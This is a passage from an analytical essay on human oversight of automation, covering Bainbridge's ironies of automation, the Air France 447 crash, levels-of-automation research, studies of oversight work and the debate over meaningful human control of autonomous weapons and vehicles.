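Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a process can fail and how easily it can be stopped. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she would have the system shut down automatically. Some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, can't be stopped immediately and must be kept stable instead. A person can do this if they have several minutes to work out what is wrong. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant.

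In intermediate cases, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised enough to perform without thinking. This requires frequent training on a realistic simulator, and enough knowledge of how the system fails to ensure that the training covers every kind of failure.

To help people notice faults, Bainbridge recommended alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", with some analysis to direct the operator to the right part of the plant. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but good control can hide a fault as it develops. Suppose a pipe is slowly becoming blocked. The controller opens a valve a little further each hour to keep the flow steady, so the flow reading looks normal until the valve is fully open and cannot compensate any more. The automation should therefore also monitor the valve for unusual movements.

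To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that idea is "laughable". A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, but trainers can set problems that are new to the trainee and teach general ways of tackling them.

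She warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Checking everything the computer does can also make performance worse, as it did in one study she cited, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking. If someone must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient.

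### The takeover on Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. According to the agency's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain had gone to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls with the autopilot flying at about 35,000 feet.

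At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes, and the computers had detected that the readings disagreed. The computers also switched to a control mode without the normal stall protection. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

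The co-pilot in the right-hand seat said "I have the controls". The aircraft was rolling to one side, and he responded with large stick movements, almost from one limit to the other. He also raised the nose, and the aircraft began to climb steeply. After 11 seconds, the other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds". Neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The other co-pilot read out warning messages, none of which identified the problem, then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. His colleague lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

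A stall warning had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected. It began again 46 seconds after the disconnection and continued for 54 seconds. The co-pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. About a minute after the disconnection, all three airspeed displays were correct again, but the aircraft was already slowing near the top of its climb, at about 38,000 feet. It stalled and began to fall.

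When the captain returned, after about a minute and a half, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning then stopped, because the measured speed had dropped so low that the computers rejected the readings it depended on, those of the wings' angle to the air. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. None of the three pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

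Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation*, by a human-factors consultant, presents the crash as an example of Bainbridge's takeover problem, and much of the investigators' evidence fits. The co-pilot's swings from side to side resemble those of the inexperienced operator Bainbridge describes, although the BEA attributed them partly to surprise and an unfamiliar control mode. Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, but the climb suggested that the pilots had not absorbed the theory. The captain, who had missed the first minute and a half, had little chance of working out what had happened.

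Other parts of the accident fit less well. The crew were paying attention, since they had changed course to avoid bad weather two minutes before the autopilot disconnected and reacted at once when it did. It is also unclear whether the co-pilots had lost a skill through disuse, because they had never trained in handling the aircraft manually at high altitude. Their simulator exercises on stalls had taken place at about 10,000 feet, and they had been expecting the warning.

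The instruments made matters worse. The crew received no message that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. Guidance bars on the main display disappeared and reappeared, and at times indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. In earlier incidents, other crews had also treated brief stall warnings as false or failed to apply the airspeed procedure. The investigators concluded that such warnings had not endangered those flights so long as speed, pitch and thrust held steady. This suggests that clearer displays, or smaller movements of the stick, might have saved Flight 447 with the same pilots.

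Designers who relied on the crew as a safeguard had assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then identify the right procedure. The BEA concluded that a surprise that destroys the pilots' understanding can defeat both steps at once, which it compared to a "common failure mode". The two steps were therefore not independent layers of protection.

### How well the argument holds up

The claims in Bainbridge's five-page paper are not equally well supported, and they differ in how much they matter when someone can safely stop the system.

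| Claim | Support given in 1983 | If stopping is safe and cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Operators inherit whatever designers could not automate | Reasoning; she noted that data on designers' errors were seldom published | Still true, but fewer of those tasks are urgent |
| Manual skill fades without use | Studies comparing experienced and inexperienced operators, but none cited for the fading itself | Matters little, because nobody has to take over |
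| Knowledge of a process forms through use | Research on operators, and general points about memory | Matters for repairs and restarting |
| A sense of the current state takes time to build | Research on operators, and their habit of arriving early | Matters little, because the operator can investigate afterwards |
| Nobody can watch a quiet display for long | Mackworth's experiments | Still matters, unless an alarm or automatic shutdown does the watching |
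| A person cannot check a better decision-maker in real time | Reasoning | Still matters, because someone has to know when to stop |

Bainbridge's claim about fading skill was plausible, but it went further than her sources established. Three years earlier, Wiener and Curry had left open how quickly skills fade and whether practice prevents it. They also asked whether there is a "warmup" delay when a passive monitor takes control, while Bainbridge largely assumed there is.

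Experiments supported the claim about vigilance, but Bainbridge's phrase "humanly impossible" goes further than their results. Wiener and Curry pointed out that most such research had tested perception, such as detecting a light, whereas monitoring an aircraft also requires thought. They gave the example of an aircraft 100 miles from its destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour. It needs 50 gallons to arrive and has 40. Even if every gauge is working and every reading is steady, the pilot has to do the calculation to see the danger.

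That example also exposes a weakness in the claim about checking a computer, which follows only if judging a decision takes the same ability as making it. A flight computer might compare far more routes than any pilot could, but a pilot can still reject a route that needs 50 gallons of fuel when there are only 40. This check would catch a gross error but miss a route that was merely not the best. Bainbridge allowed for such judgments when she wrote that people could decide whether results were acceptable. Her argument is strongest where a wrong answer looks just like a right one, which is a particular concern with AI.

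Her examples came mostly from process plants, where trained staff had often run the process by hand. The monitoring problem seems to extend well beyond such plants. Janssen and colleagues cite a review of research on driving assistance, which suggested that automation makes drivers more likely to do other things, leaving them less aware of the road and slower to respond to alerts. Drivers have far less training than plant operators and may have only seconds to react, but they usually drive by hand as well, so some of their skills get regular use.

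Bainbridge objects to relying on a person without giving them the practice, information and time that the job requires. The objection does not show that a plant would be safer with nobody in the control room. She expected people to remain, partly because automating some operations would cost more than the product was worth and partly because the public would not accept dangerous systems without human operators.

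The objection is much weaker where stopping is easy. If a packaging machine jams, a sensor can cut the power, and a mechanic can then look for the fault without time pressure. But a stop has to leave the system in a safe state. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically within seconds, and the damage came afterwards, because the fuel kept producing heat and still needed water.

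## The design reply: build automation that its supervisor can work with

Bainbridge traced many of the operator's difficulties to the way engineers divide the work, automating what they can and leaving the rest to the operator. Some designers find this encouraging, because engineers can divide the work differently. In their view, when an operator misses a fault, the job itself was often badly designed, and the remedy is to redesign it, starting with the choice of what to automate.

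### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale for making that choice came from work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms with varying amounts of help from a computer. Many undersea jobs differ each time, so engineers could not automate them completely. In one experimental system at MIT, an operator could record the steps for unscrewing a nut and have the arm repeat them at the press of a button. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

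Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels of automation. The table shortens the version in Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
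| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

A person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. If the operator falls asleep, a level 5 system stops, but a level 6 system continues. At level 7 the operator learns of an action only after it has happened, and at level 8 and above may never learn of it.

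The list spread far beyond underwater work, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken it more seriously than expected. One weakness is that it gives a single number to a job with several parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Engineers can set each stage anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. Under the model, they compare settings first by their effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then by how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

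Suppose a hospital wants a system to monitor patients after surgery. The hospital could automate only the first two stages. The system would then collect readings, flag a dangerous fall in blood pressure and name a likely cause, but a doctor would choose the treatment and a nurse would set the drug pump. Or the hospital could also let the system choose the dose and adjust the pump unless someone vetoes the change within 60 seconds, as at level 6.

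On most nights the second setting is better, because the patient gets the drug sooner. But if a sensor slips and gives a reading that is much too low, both settings report a false emergency. At the first setting, the doctor has to choose a dose, which is a reason to look at the patient, who may be sitting up and talking. At the second, the pump delivers an unnecessary drug unless someone notices within a minute. Staff using the second setting also get less practice at choosing doses, so they may be slower to recognise a strange one.

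### The cost of automating the choice

The psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Wickens, examined this trade-off in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher level or a later stage counted as a higher degree. For each measure, they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if the measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 if it fell every time, and 0 if there was no consistent trend.

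| Measure | Number of studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it broke down and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped while it worked but made the consequences worse when it failed. Onnasch and colleagues called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that "the higher they are, the farther they fall". The average result for situation awareness combines mixed findings: five studies found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

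They placed the critical threshold between analysing information and choosing an action, which is also the difference between the two hospital settings. In the six studies that compared automation on either side of this line, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They attribute this to people keeping a better grasp of the situation when they choose actions themselves, which makes them readier to take over. Onnasch and colleagues found no level of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, although earlier researchers had often recommended a medium level. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever having to take over is a serious concern.

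The evidence for the exact position of the threshold is thin. Judging by the results listed for each study, only two of those six measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure of −0.90 comes from two experiments. The participants in most of the 18 studies were students, who had no professional skill to lose. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, the analysis used rankings, which show whether performance fell but not by how much.

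One of the 18 studies, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), also provides contrary evidence. Participants had a lower workload and better situation awareness when the computer selected the option. When person and computer generated the options jointly, they did worse than either did alone, so sharing a stage is not necessarily a safe compromise.

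The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning more broadly doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in a complex workplace, because they regard the behaviour of complex systems as essentially unpredictable. They would rather build design principles from research in complex settings. If they are right, the threshold gives a hospital reason to test the second setting carefully, but the hospital cannot use it to predict how staff on a busy ward will respond.

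### What a display has to show

Even when the work is divided well, the supervisor must be able to follow what is happening. In 1988, the American engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three parts: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. An operator can succeed at one part and still fail at the next.

In Wiener and Curry's example of an aircraft short of fuel, the pilot perceives that 40 gallons remain and that the destination is 100 miles away, understands that the flight needs 50 gallons, and projects that the tanks will be empty in 24 minutes, 20 miles short of the airport. A row of gauges supports only perception and leaves the pilot to do the arithmetic. A display that shows a shortage of 10 gallons supports understanding, and a map that marks where the fuel will run out supports projection.

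A good display must also show the state of the automation. The crew of Air France 447 could see that the autopilot had disconnected, but no message indicated that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. Endsley later wrote 20 guidelines for such systems. According to Shneiderman, they include making the automation transparent and using it for routine tasks rather than higher-level thinking.

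However, a display that does the pilot's arithmetic is itself automating the analysis. If the fuel gauge is wrong, the map will be wrong too, and it may look more convincing than the gauge. The pilot therefore still needs to see the original readings, and preferably another source, such as a record of the fuel burned.

Onnasch and colleagues found no evidence that clearer displays of the automated process reduced the harm from a breakdown, but they had too few studies to rule out a benefit. The case for better displays rests more on accidents such as Three Mile Island, where a light showed the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's position.

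### Control and automation as separate scales

The ten levels imply that people must give up control as automation increases. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, calls the list "mind-limiting" for this reason. He sees the same fault in the six levels that car engineers use for self-driving. He puts human control and automation on separate scales and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both.

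A phone camera's automation, for example, gives the user more control over the result. The camera sets the focus and aperture, adjusts to the light and compensates for shaking hands without user input. The user still decides what to photograph, sees the picture before taking it, and can tap the screen if the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it.

Shneiderman also applies the idea to pain relief after surgery, where a mistake can do more harm than a bad photograph. With existing devices, a patient can squeeze a trigger to receive a dose of painkiller. The device then blocks further doses for six to ten minutes and limits the total over several hours. In his more automated version, sensors and machine learning would help choose a suitable dose, while staff in a control centre would watch hundreds of devices for faults. The patient would keep the trigger, since no sensor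 can measure how much pain a person feels.

Shneiderman does not want human control everywhere. Airbags and pacemakers must act faster than a person can, so he would rely on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. People can also have too much control, so jet aircraft have an interlock that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows the aircraft is on the ground.

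Recent writers still use the two scales but differ about fast systems. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) says the right position on them depends on context, including whether a task needs quick automatic action. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns against high autonomy with little human control, citing trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before anyone can react. Shneiderman is less worried about that case, because market managers with good records of the trades can often repair the damage afterwards.

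Shneiderman's examples answer only part of the human-factors objection. The camera user is taking a picture and can see at once if it is out of focus, whereas a control-room operator may wait months for a fault. He acknowledges that fading skills and staying vigilant remain open problems. He also calls for objective measures of control and automation. Until these exist, it is hard to test a designer's claim that a system is high on both.

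### Dividing oversight between people

Another way to improve the job is to divide it among several people. Gaube and colleagues describe a task layer, which consists of the task, the AI system, its users and the rules they work under. They surround this with an oversight layer, made up of the people who monitor and intervene in the task layer, along with their tools and organisation. They then divide oversight into at least three layers, which work over different periods and have different powers.

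Their main example is an AI tool that examines brain scans for bleeding, highlights suspicious regions and gives the probability of a haemorrhage. In real-time oversight, a radiologist checks the result for one patient and corrects it if necessary before anyone acts on it. The same radiologist may also use the tool to make the diagnosis, so one person can belong to both the task layer and the oversight layer.

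Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many patients. A clinical safety officer might track missed bleeds and false alarms, a committee might restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and developers might retrain it. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require retraining.

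A hospital needs more than the first layer, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a group of hospitals buys new scanners and the tool's miss rate doubles from 2% to 4%. If a radiologist sees 50 patients with bleeds each month, the tool would miss an average of two of them instead of one, and the radiologist could easily attribute the difference to chance. Across 20 such radiologists, the average rises from 20 misses a month to 40, which a safety officer has a good chance of noticing. But the officer can notice only if someone later finds and records the missed bleeds, so systemic oversight still depends on careful work by individual doctors.

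Gaube and colleagues also list what each overseer needs. To monitor a system, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment. A junior doctor, for instance, might recognise a false alarm but have no authority to cancel the emergency treatment it has triggered.

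They turned these requirements into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed that two appointed overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. This shows that the template can expose a gap in a plan, but the researchers did not measure whether it reduces harm.

### The overseer's working day

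A well-planned job can still go wrong if people don't do it as planned. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, saw this happen in four design workshops. They asked 12 people with grading experience, half from computer science and half from psychology, to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each.

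Most of them started grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the system's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One participant knew the task was oversight but said the layout of the answers had prompted a return to "old habits of grading exams". After discussing this, the groups proposed checking only some of the tests, such as those with unusual answers, zero marks or full marks. One group wanted to look for students who might fail because the system had given them too few points.

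The groups then drew their ideal interfaces on paper. All the designs included ways to sort or group the answers, and some added reminders to take a break or finish. Two groups left out the option to accept or reject each grade because it would have encouraged people to regrade everything. The participants also wanted a clearly defined role, information about the system's strengths and weaknesses, work that made a difference, and contact with other people. The researchers combined these requests with a psychological theory of good work into 12 points for designers to consider.

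A popular request was to begin with the grades in which the system had least confidence, "where they need me most", as one participant put it. If a filter picked out 10 of the 82 answers, the overseer would have two minutes for each. But a wrong grade given with high confidence would remain among the 72 that nobody opened. The overseer would depend on the system to flag its own mistakes, like an operator who looks at the plant only when an alarm sounds. Checking a few high-confidence grades at random would reduce this dependence.

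The workshops lasted only a few hours, and nobody tested whether the paper designs would help people catch more errors. A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course where an AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. As part of their job, the tutors read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved.

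The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but they also found the work repetitive and did not know whether their comments had any effect. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students.

In the ninth week, the researchers introduced a new interface that let the tutors choose conversations by criteria such as length, save them for later, discuss them with one another and message students. The tutors also received feedback on their comments. The researchers used the comments written so far to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly to shorten its explanations and make its hints reveal less of the answer.

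The tutors liked the filter, which let them concentrate on more interesting conversations, and said that sharing examples created a sense of community. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery. But they still found the task repetitive and were still unsure whether their comments mattered, since the assistant had changed only once. All but one also rated the work's connection to other people as unchanged or lower, even though they had praised the new contact with their peers. Faas and colleagues suggest that the sharing feature may have made the tutors more aware of how little contact they had with students.

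More fundamentally, the tutors had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. An interface can show tutors where they disagree and help them discuss it. But someone in charge of the course has to decide how much help the assistant should give, or the standard will depend on which tutor reads the conversation.

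The study had only eight tutors, about three weeks of using the new interface and no comparison group, so it cannot show how much each change helped. The end of term may also have affected the ratings. The researchers did not measure whether the tutors detected more of the assistant's errors. The clearest finding is that a better screen did not give the tutors a sense of purpose when their work rarely changed the system.

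### Time and expertise

Critics can accept all these improvements and still object that design cannot supply time or expertise that the overseer lacks. A clearer display might show an emergency doctor that a brain scan is doubtful, but it cannot give that doctor a radiologist's training, or ten free minutes when other patients are waiting.

Gaube and colleagues recognise much of this. They warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and that explanations do not guarantee understanding. Using AI may also erode the expertise that overseers need. They think real-time oversight may be impossible where many AI agents interact.

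Designers reply that the time a supervisor has is partly a design choice. Engineers can make a system wait for approval, make its actions reversible, or move the checking to a later stage. The tutors could not have followed all 2,493 student interactions with the assistant as they happened, but they could read a selection afterwards. Later checking works when a mistake can be corrected before it does much harm. This is usually true of a misleading hint in a statistics exercise, but not of an unnecessary dose from a drug pump.

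Expertise takes longer to provide. An organisation can leave some decisions to its staff so that they stay in practice, pay for regular training, and send difficult cases to a specialist. Gaube and colleagues count such arrangements as part of the design of oversight, alongside the screen and the software. Including them makes the designers' position much stronger, but an interface designer cannot put them in place alone. Managers must pay for the extra staff hours, and they may have bought the system to reduce those hours.

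When an organisation cannot provide enough time or expertise, designers have reason not to rely on a person. Shneiderman's answer for airbags is to test them thoroughly before use and monitor their performance across many cars. For complex AI systems, Gaube and colleagues suggest setting limits before deployment on what the system can do. Under both approaches, people still work before the system acts or after it has acted many times, when they have longer to think.

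## Meaningful human control: from weapons talks to a theory of responsibility

Designers who improve an overseer's job want that person to catch more errors. Campaigners against autonomous weapons worried instead that someone might be present when a machine killed people, and might even press the button, without having decided anything. They called what such a person lacks "meaningful human control". Philosophers and engineers have since adopted the phrase, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

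### Article 36 and the Pentagon

The group Article 36 is named after a treaty article that obliges countries to check whether new weapons are lawful. In early 2013, the British government was promising that its weapons would always be under human control. The group replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what counted as control. Article 36 asked for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

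The argument had two premises. Hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control at all. But a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not control the attack in any sense worth having. (US Patriot missile batteries had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 with crews formally in charge.)

The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". Under the laws of war, commanders must judge for each attack whether the target is military and whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive. If they could switch on a weapon for a month across a province and call that one attack, a single decision would cover deaths that nobody had considered. In comments on a UN draft, Article 36 (2024) argued that autonomous weapons raise legal and ethical problems because the user may not know which target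 the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

Diplomats took up the phrase at the first UN expert meeting on these weapons, in 2014. An open letter published by the Future of Life Institute spread it further in 2015. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) trace the term to that letter in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, but Article 36 had been using it for two years when the letter appeared.

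The US Department of Defense already had its own wording in Directive 3000.09, from November 2012, which requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept the phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023. According to the US Congressional Research Service, the phrase means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden attack.

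Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre examined the campaigners' phrase in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Scharre had led the working group that drafted the directive. They warned against a definition so strict that long-accepted weapons would not meet it, since soldiers have always used weapons they could not steer or recall after firing. Their own definition requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the use is lawful, and that proper design, testing and training allow them to control the weapon effectively. On this definition, control can lie in the decision to launch, if that decision is informed.

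Neither phrase comes with an official test, so any comparison involves some interpretation. The table reads "control" as Article 36 does, attack by attack.

| Weapon and use | Meaningful human control | Appropriate human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A missile homes in on a warship that the crew has identified | Allows it | Allows it |
| A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles automatically while the crew watches, ready to switch it off | Probably allows it | Allows it |
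| A drone searches a large area for hours and attacks any radar that matches its profile | Probably forbids it, because nobody knows which radar it will strike | Allows it if the commander had good reason to expect only lawful targets |
| A soldier fires whenever a screen names a target, without knowing why | Forbids it | Probably forbids it |

The two standards differ mainly over the searching drone. A government could satisfy the American demand for "judgment" with a decision about an area and a type of target, made hours before anyone knew the facts of the particular attack, whereas Article 36 would want someone to have considered that attack. Article 36 also needs the word "meaningful", because the soldier at the screen exercises no judgment but does control the weapon, since nothing happens until the soldier fires. A government could therefore meet a demand for "control" alone by giving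 someone a button to press.

Horowitz and Scharre also noticed that supporters of meaningful human control disagreed about its legal status. Some thought it only described what the laws of war already require of anyone who uses a weapon, while others wanted it as an additional rule. Diplomats were still arguing about this eleven years later.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, thought the debate lacked a theory of control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they built one from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people control an action, in the sense that matters for responsibility, when it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. For example, a shopkeeper who walks to work every morning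 but would stay at home if the street flooded is responding to reasons. Someone with an irresistible compulsion to make the same walk would set out even in a flood, and so lacks control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to a whole system of people, machines and organisations. They set two conditions.

The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. To test this, one asks how the system would have behaved if the reasons or the facts had been different. Suppose a missile recognises tanks only by the heat of their engines, and a school bus gives off similar heat. Everyone involved has an overwhelming reason to spare the bus, but that reason does not affect where the missile goes.

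The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. Fischer and Ravizza had used tracing to explain why a drunk driver is to blame for a crash. The driver may be unable to steer at the moment of impact, but could foresee this when deciding to drink.

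A system can meet either condition without the other. If an engineer knows that a car cannot detect cyclists at dusk and sells it anyway, the harm traces to someone who understood, but the car does not track the reasons for avoiding cyclists. Another car might have learned from millions of examples to give cyclists plenty of room, while nobody at the company can explain when it would stop doing so. That car tracks the right reasons, at least so far, but it may not meet the tracing condition.

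### A car that hands control back

Calvert and colleagues apply both conditions to cars that drive themselves some of the time. They distinguish meaningful control from operational control, the ability to work the steering, brakes and accelerator.

Imagine such a car on a motorway at 100 kilometres an hour. It approaches roadworks that it cannot interpret, and asks the driver to take over. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to do so. At that speed, the car covers about 56 metres in 2 seconds and about 720 metres in 26. If it gives 10 seconds' notice, a quick driver has time to look around and choose a lane, but the slowest driver will reach the barriers well before being ready. (The drivers in that research were in a simulator and under no urgency, so the slowest times may overstate the delay in an emergency. They also had nothing to make sense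 of as confusing as a badly marked lane closure.)

Suppose the slow driver grabs the wheel after three seconds, still working out what is happening, and hits a barrier. The driver had operational control, since turning the wheel would have turned the car. The law may well treat the driver as in charge. But tracking failed, because the driver's strong reason for avoiding the barrier could not affect the car's path until the driver had seen the barrier and understood it.

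Whether tracing failed depends on what people knew beforehand. A driver might resemble the drunk driver if they had practised handovers, knew that the car could not cope with roadworks and still chose to watch a film, but not if they had seen only an advertisement for a self-driving car. The engineers might have understood the car's limits but assumed that drivers would compensate for them, while the drivers assumed that the engineers had already done so. In that case, nobody both understood the danger and saw it as their own responsibility.

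The theory also allows for meaningful human control without operational control. A passenger in a car with no steering wheel cannot operate it, but the car could still be under meaningful human control if it slows for pedestrians, stays on roads where its makers have tested it, and has makers who know its limits and accept responsibility for them. Calvert and colleagues stress that the conditions concern the capacities of the system as a whole, regardless of who performs a particular task. So the manufacturer could fix the roadworks problem without requiring a more alert driver, by giving longer notice or having the car stop safely by itself if nobody responds.

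One difficulty is deciding which reasons are relevant. Calvert and colleagues separate proximal reasons, which are specific and personal, from distal ones, which are general. A driver late for work may want to overtake, while society wants nobody hurt. A car that does not overtake tracks the distal reason at the expense of the proximal one. This is presumably right on a blind bend, but the theory gives engineers no method for ranking reasons in less obvious cases. Calvert and colleagues describe meaningful human control as a control philosophy that does not itself provide an operational theory of control.

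### Human-factors researchers join the debate

Human-factors researchers entered the debate largely through NATO, where the science organisation's panel on human factors and medicine held workshops on meaningful human control of AI-based systems. At a NATO meeting in 2019, Boardman and Butcher, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, had already set out what a person needs to be in control: a free choice, time to make it, an adequate grasp of the situation, the ability to predict what the system will do, and some means of changing it.

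Human-factors researchers know how to study these conditions in the laboratory, and a person can meet all but one of them. The pilots of Air France 447, for example, had working controls and were free to use them, but never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

In *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, Johnsen and Park (2025) apply the concept to oil platforms, ships and remote control rooms, and argue that it is more useful there than human oversight, a term they take from the EU's AI Act. They define meaningful human control as the ability of a system, including its people, technology and organisation, to be controlled by humans to avoid accidents, given what humans can and cannot do.

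Johnsen and Park prefer meaningful human control mainly because it makes the company answer for the conditions of the job. A company can claim oversight once it has put someone at a screen with a stop button, but to claim control in their sense, it would have to show that this person could cope, given the alarms, staffing, training and risks of night work. They would begin with design, because removing a hazard works better than training someone to handle it, then turn to operations, and then to learning from accidents. Investigators would treat "human error" as a starting point for asking why the operator's action made sense at the time.

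Johnsen and Park would not blame an operator who had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new situation. They cite an alarm standard under which an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, or one every ten minutes. The pilots who landed US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009, after birds had disabled both engines, took two minutes to decide. Johnsen and Park regard this as an exceptional minimum, because the pilots were very experienced and had an excellent cockpit.

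Many workplaces fall short of this standard. When Norway's petroleum safety regulator audited alarms at installations in 2021 and 2022, it criticised all but one. In sources that Calvert and colleagues cite, operators of the systems that hold ships in position described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic".

Johnsen and Park's case for the new term is weaker than their case for the practices they recommend. They drew on a literature review, interviews with experts and studies of accidents, but did not compare companies that aim for control with companies that aim for oversight. Most of the practices are established human-factors engineering, which a company could also adopt under the name of oversight. Gaube and colleagues, for instance, already require overseers to have authority, skill and a feasible way to intervene. Johnsen and Park's definition also concerns avoiding accidents, which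 a plant could do very well even if nobody were responsible for its rare failures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, by contrast, wanted to know when someone is responsible for what a system does.

### Is the phrase too vague to test?

Critics object that nobody can tell whether a given system complies when so many definitions are in use. Two inspectors might agree on every fact about the searching drone, including how far it flies and how often it misidentifies a radar, and still disagree about whether its commander has meaningful control.

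Supporters reply that the label matters less than the conditions it stands for. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) accepted "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the wording then in the UN draft, as another name for the same requirement. Panama's delegate told the final session of the expert talks that, after more than ten years of discussion, human control was neither new nor vague, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

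The German parliament's research paper *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) lists criteria for human control, including understanding the system, predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervention and the attribution of responsibility. Some of these can be measured. An examiner could show operators a series of situations, ask what the weapon would do in each, and compare their answers with its behaviour in trials. The examiner could also measure how long operators need to stop the weapon.

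The criteria don't specify how much control is enough. For example, they set no threshold for judging whether operators who predict the weapon's behavior correctly nine times in ten have meaningful control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the same UN session that the draft's measures set no maximum area or period of operation, and regarded this generality as a reason why states could accept all of them. Legal rules often lack numerical thresholds, and military lawyers apply one such rule, against excessive civilian harm, every day. But lawyers have had decades of practice and argument to clarify that rule, and much less to clarify meaningful human control.

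### Control before the final decision

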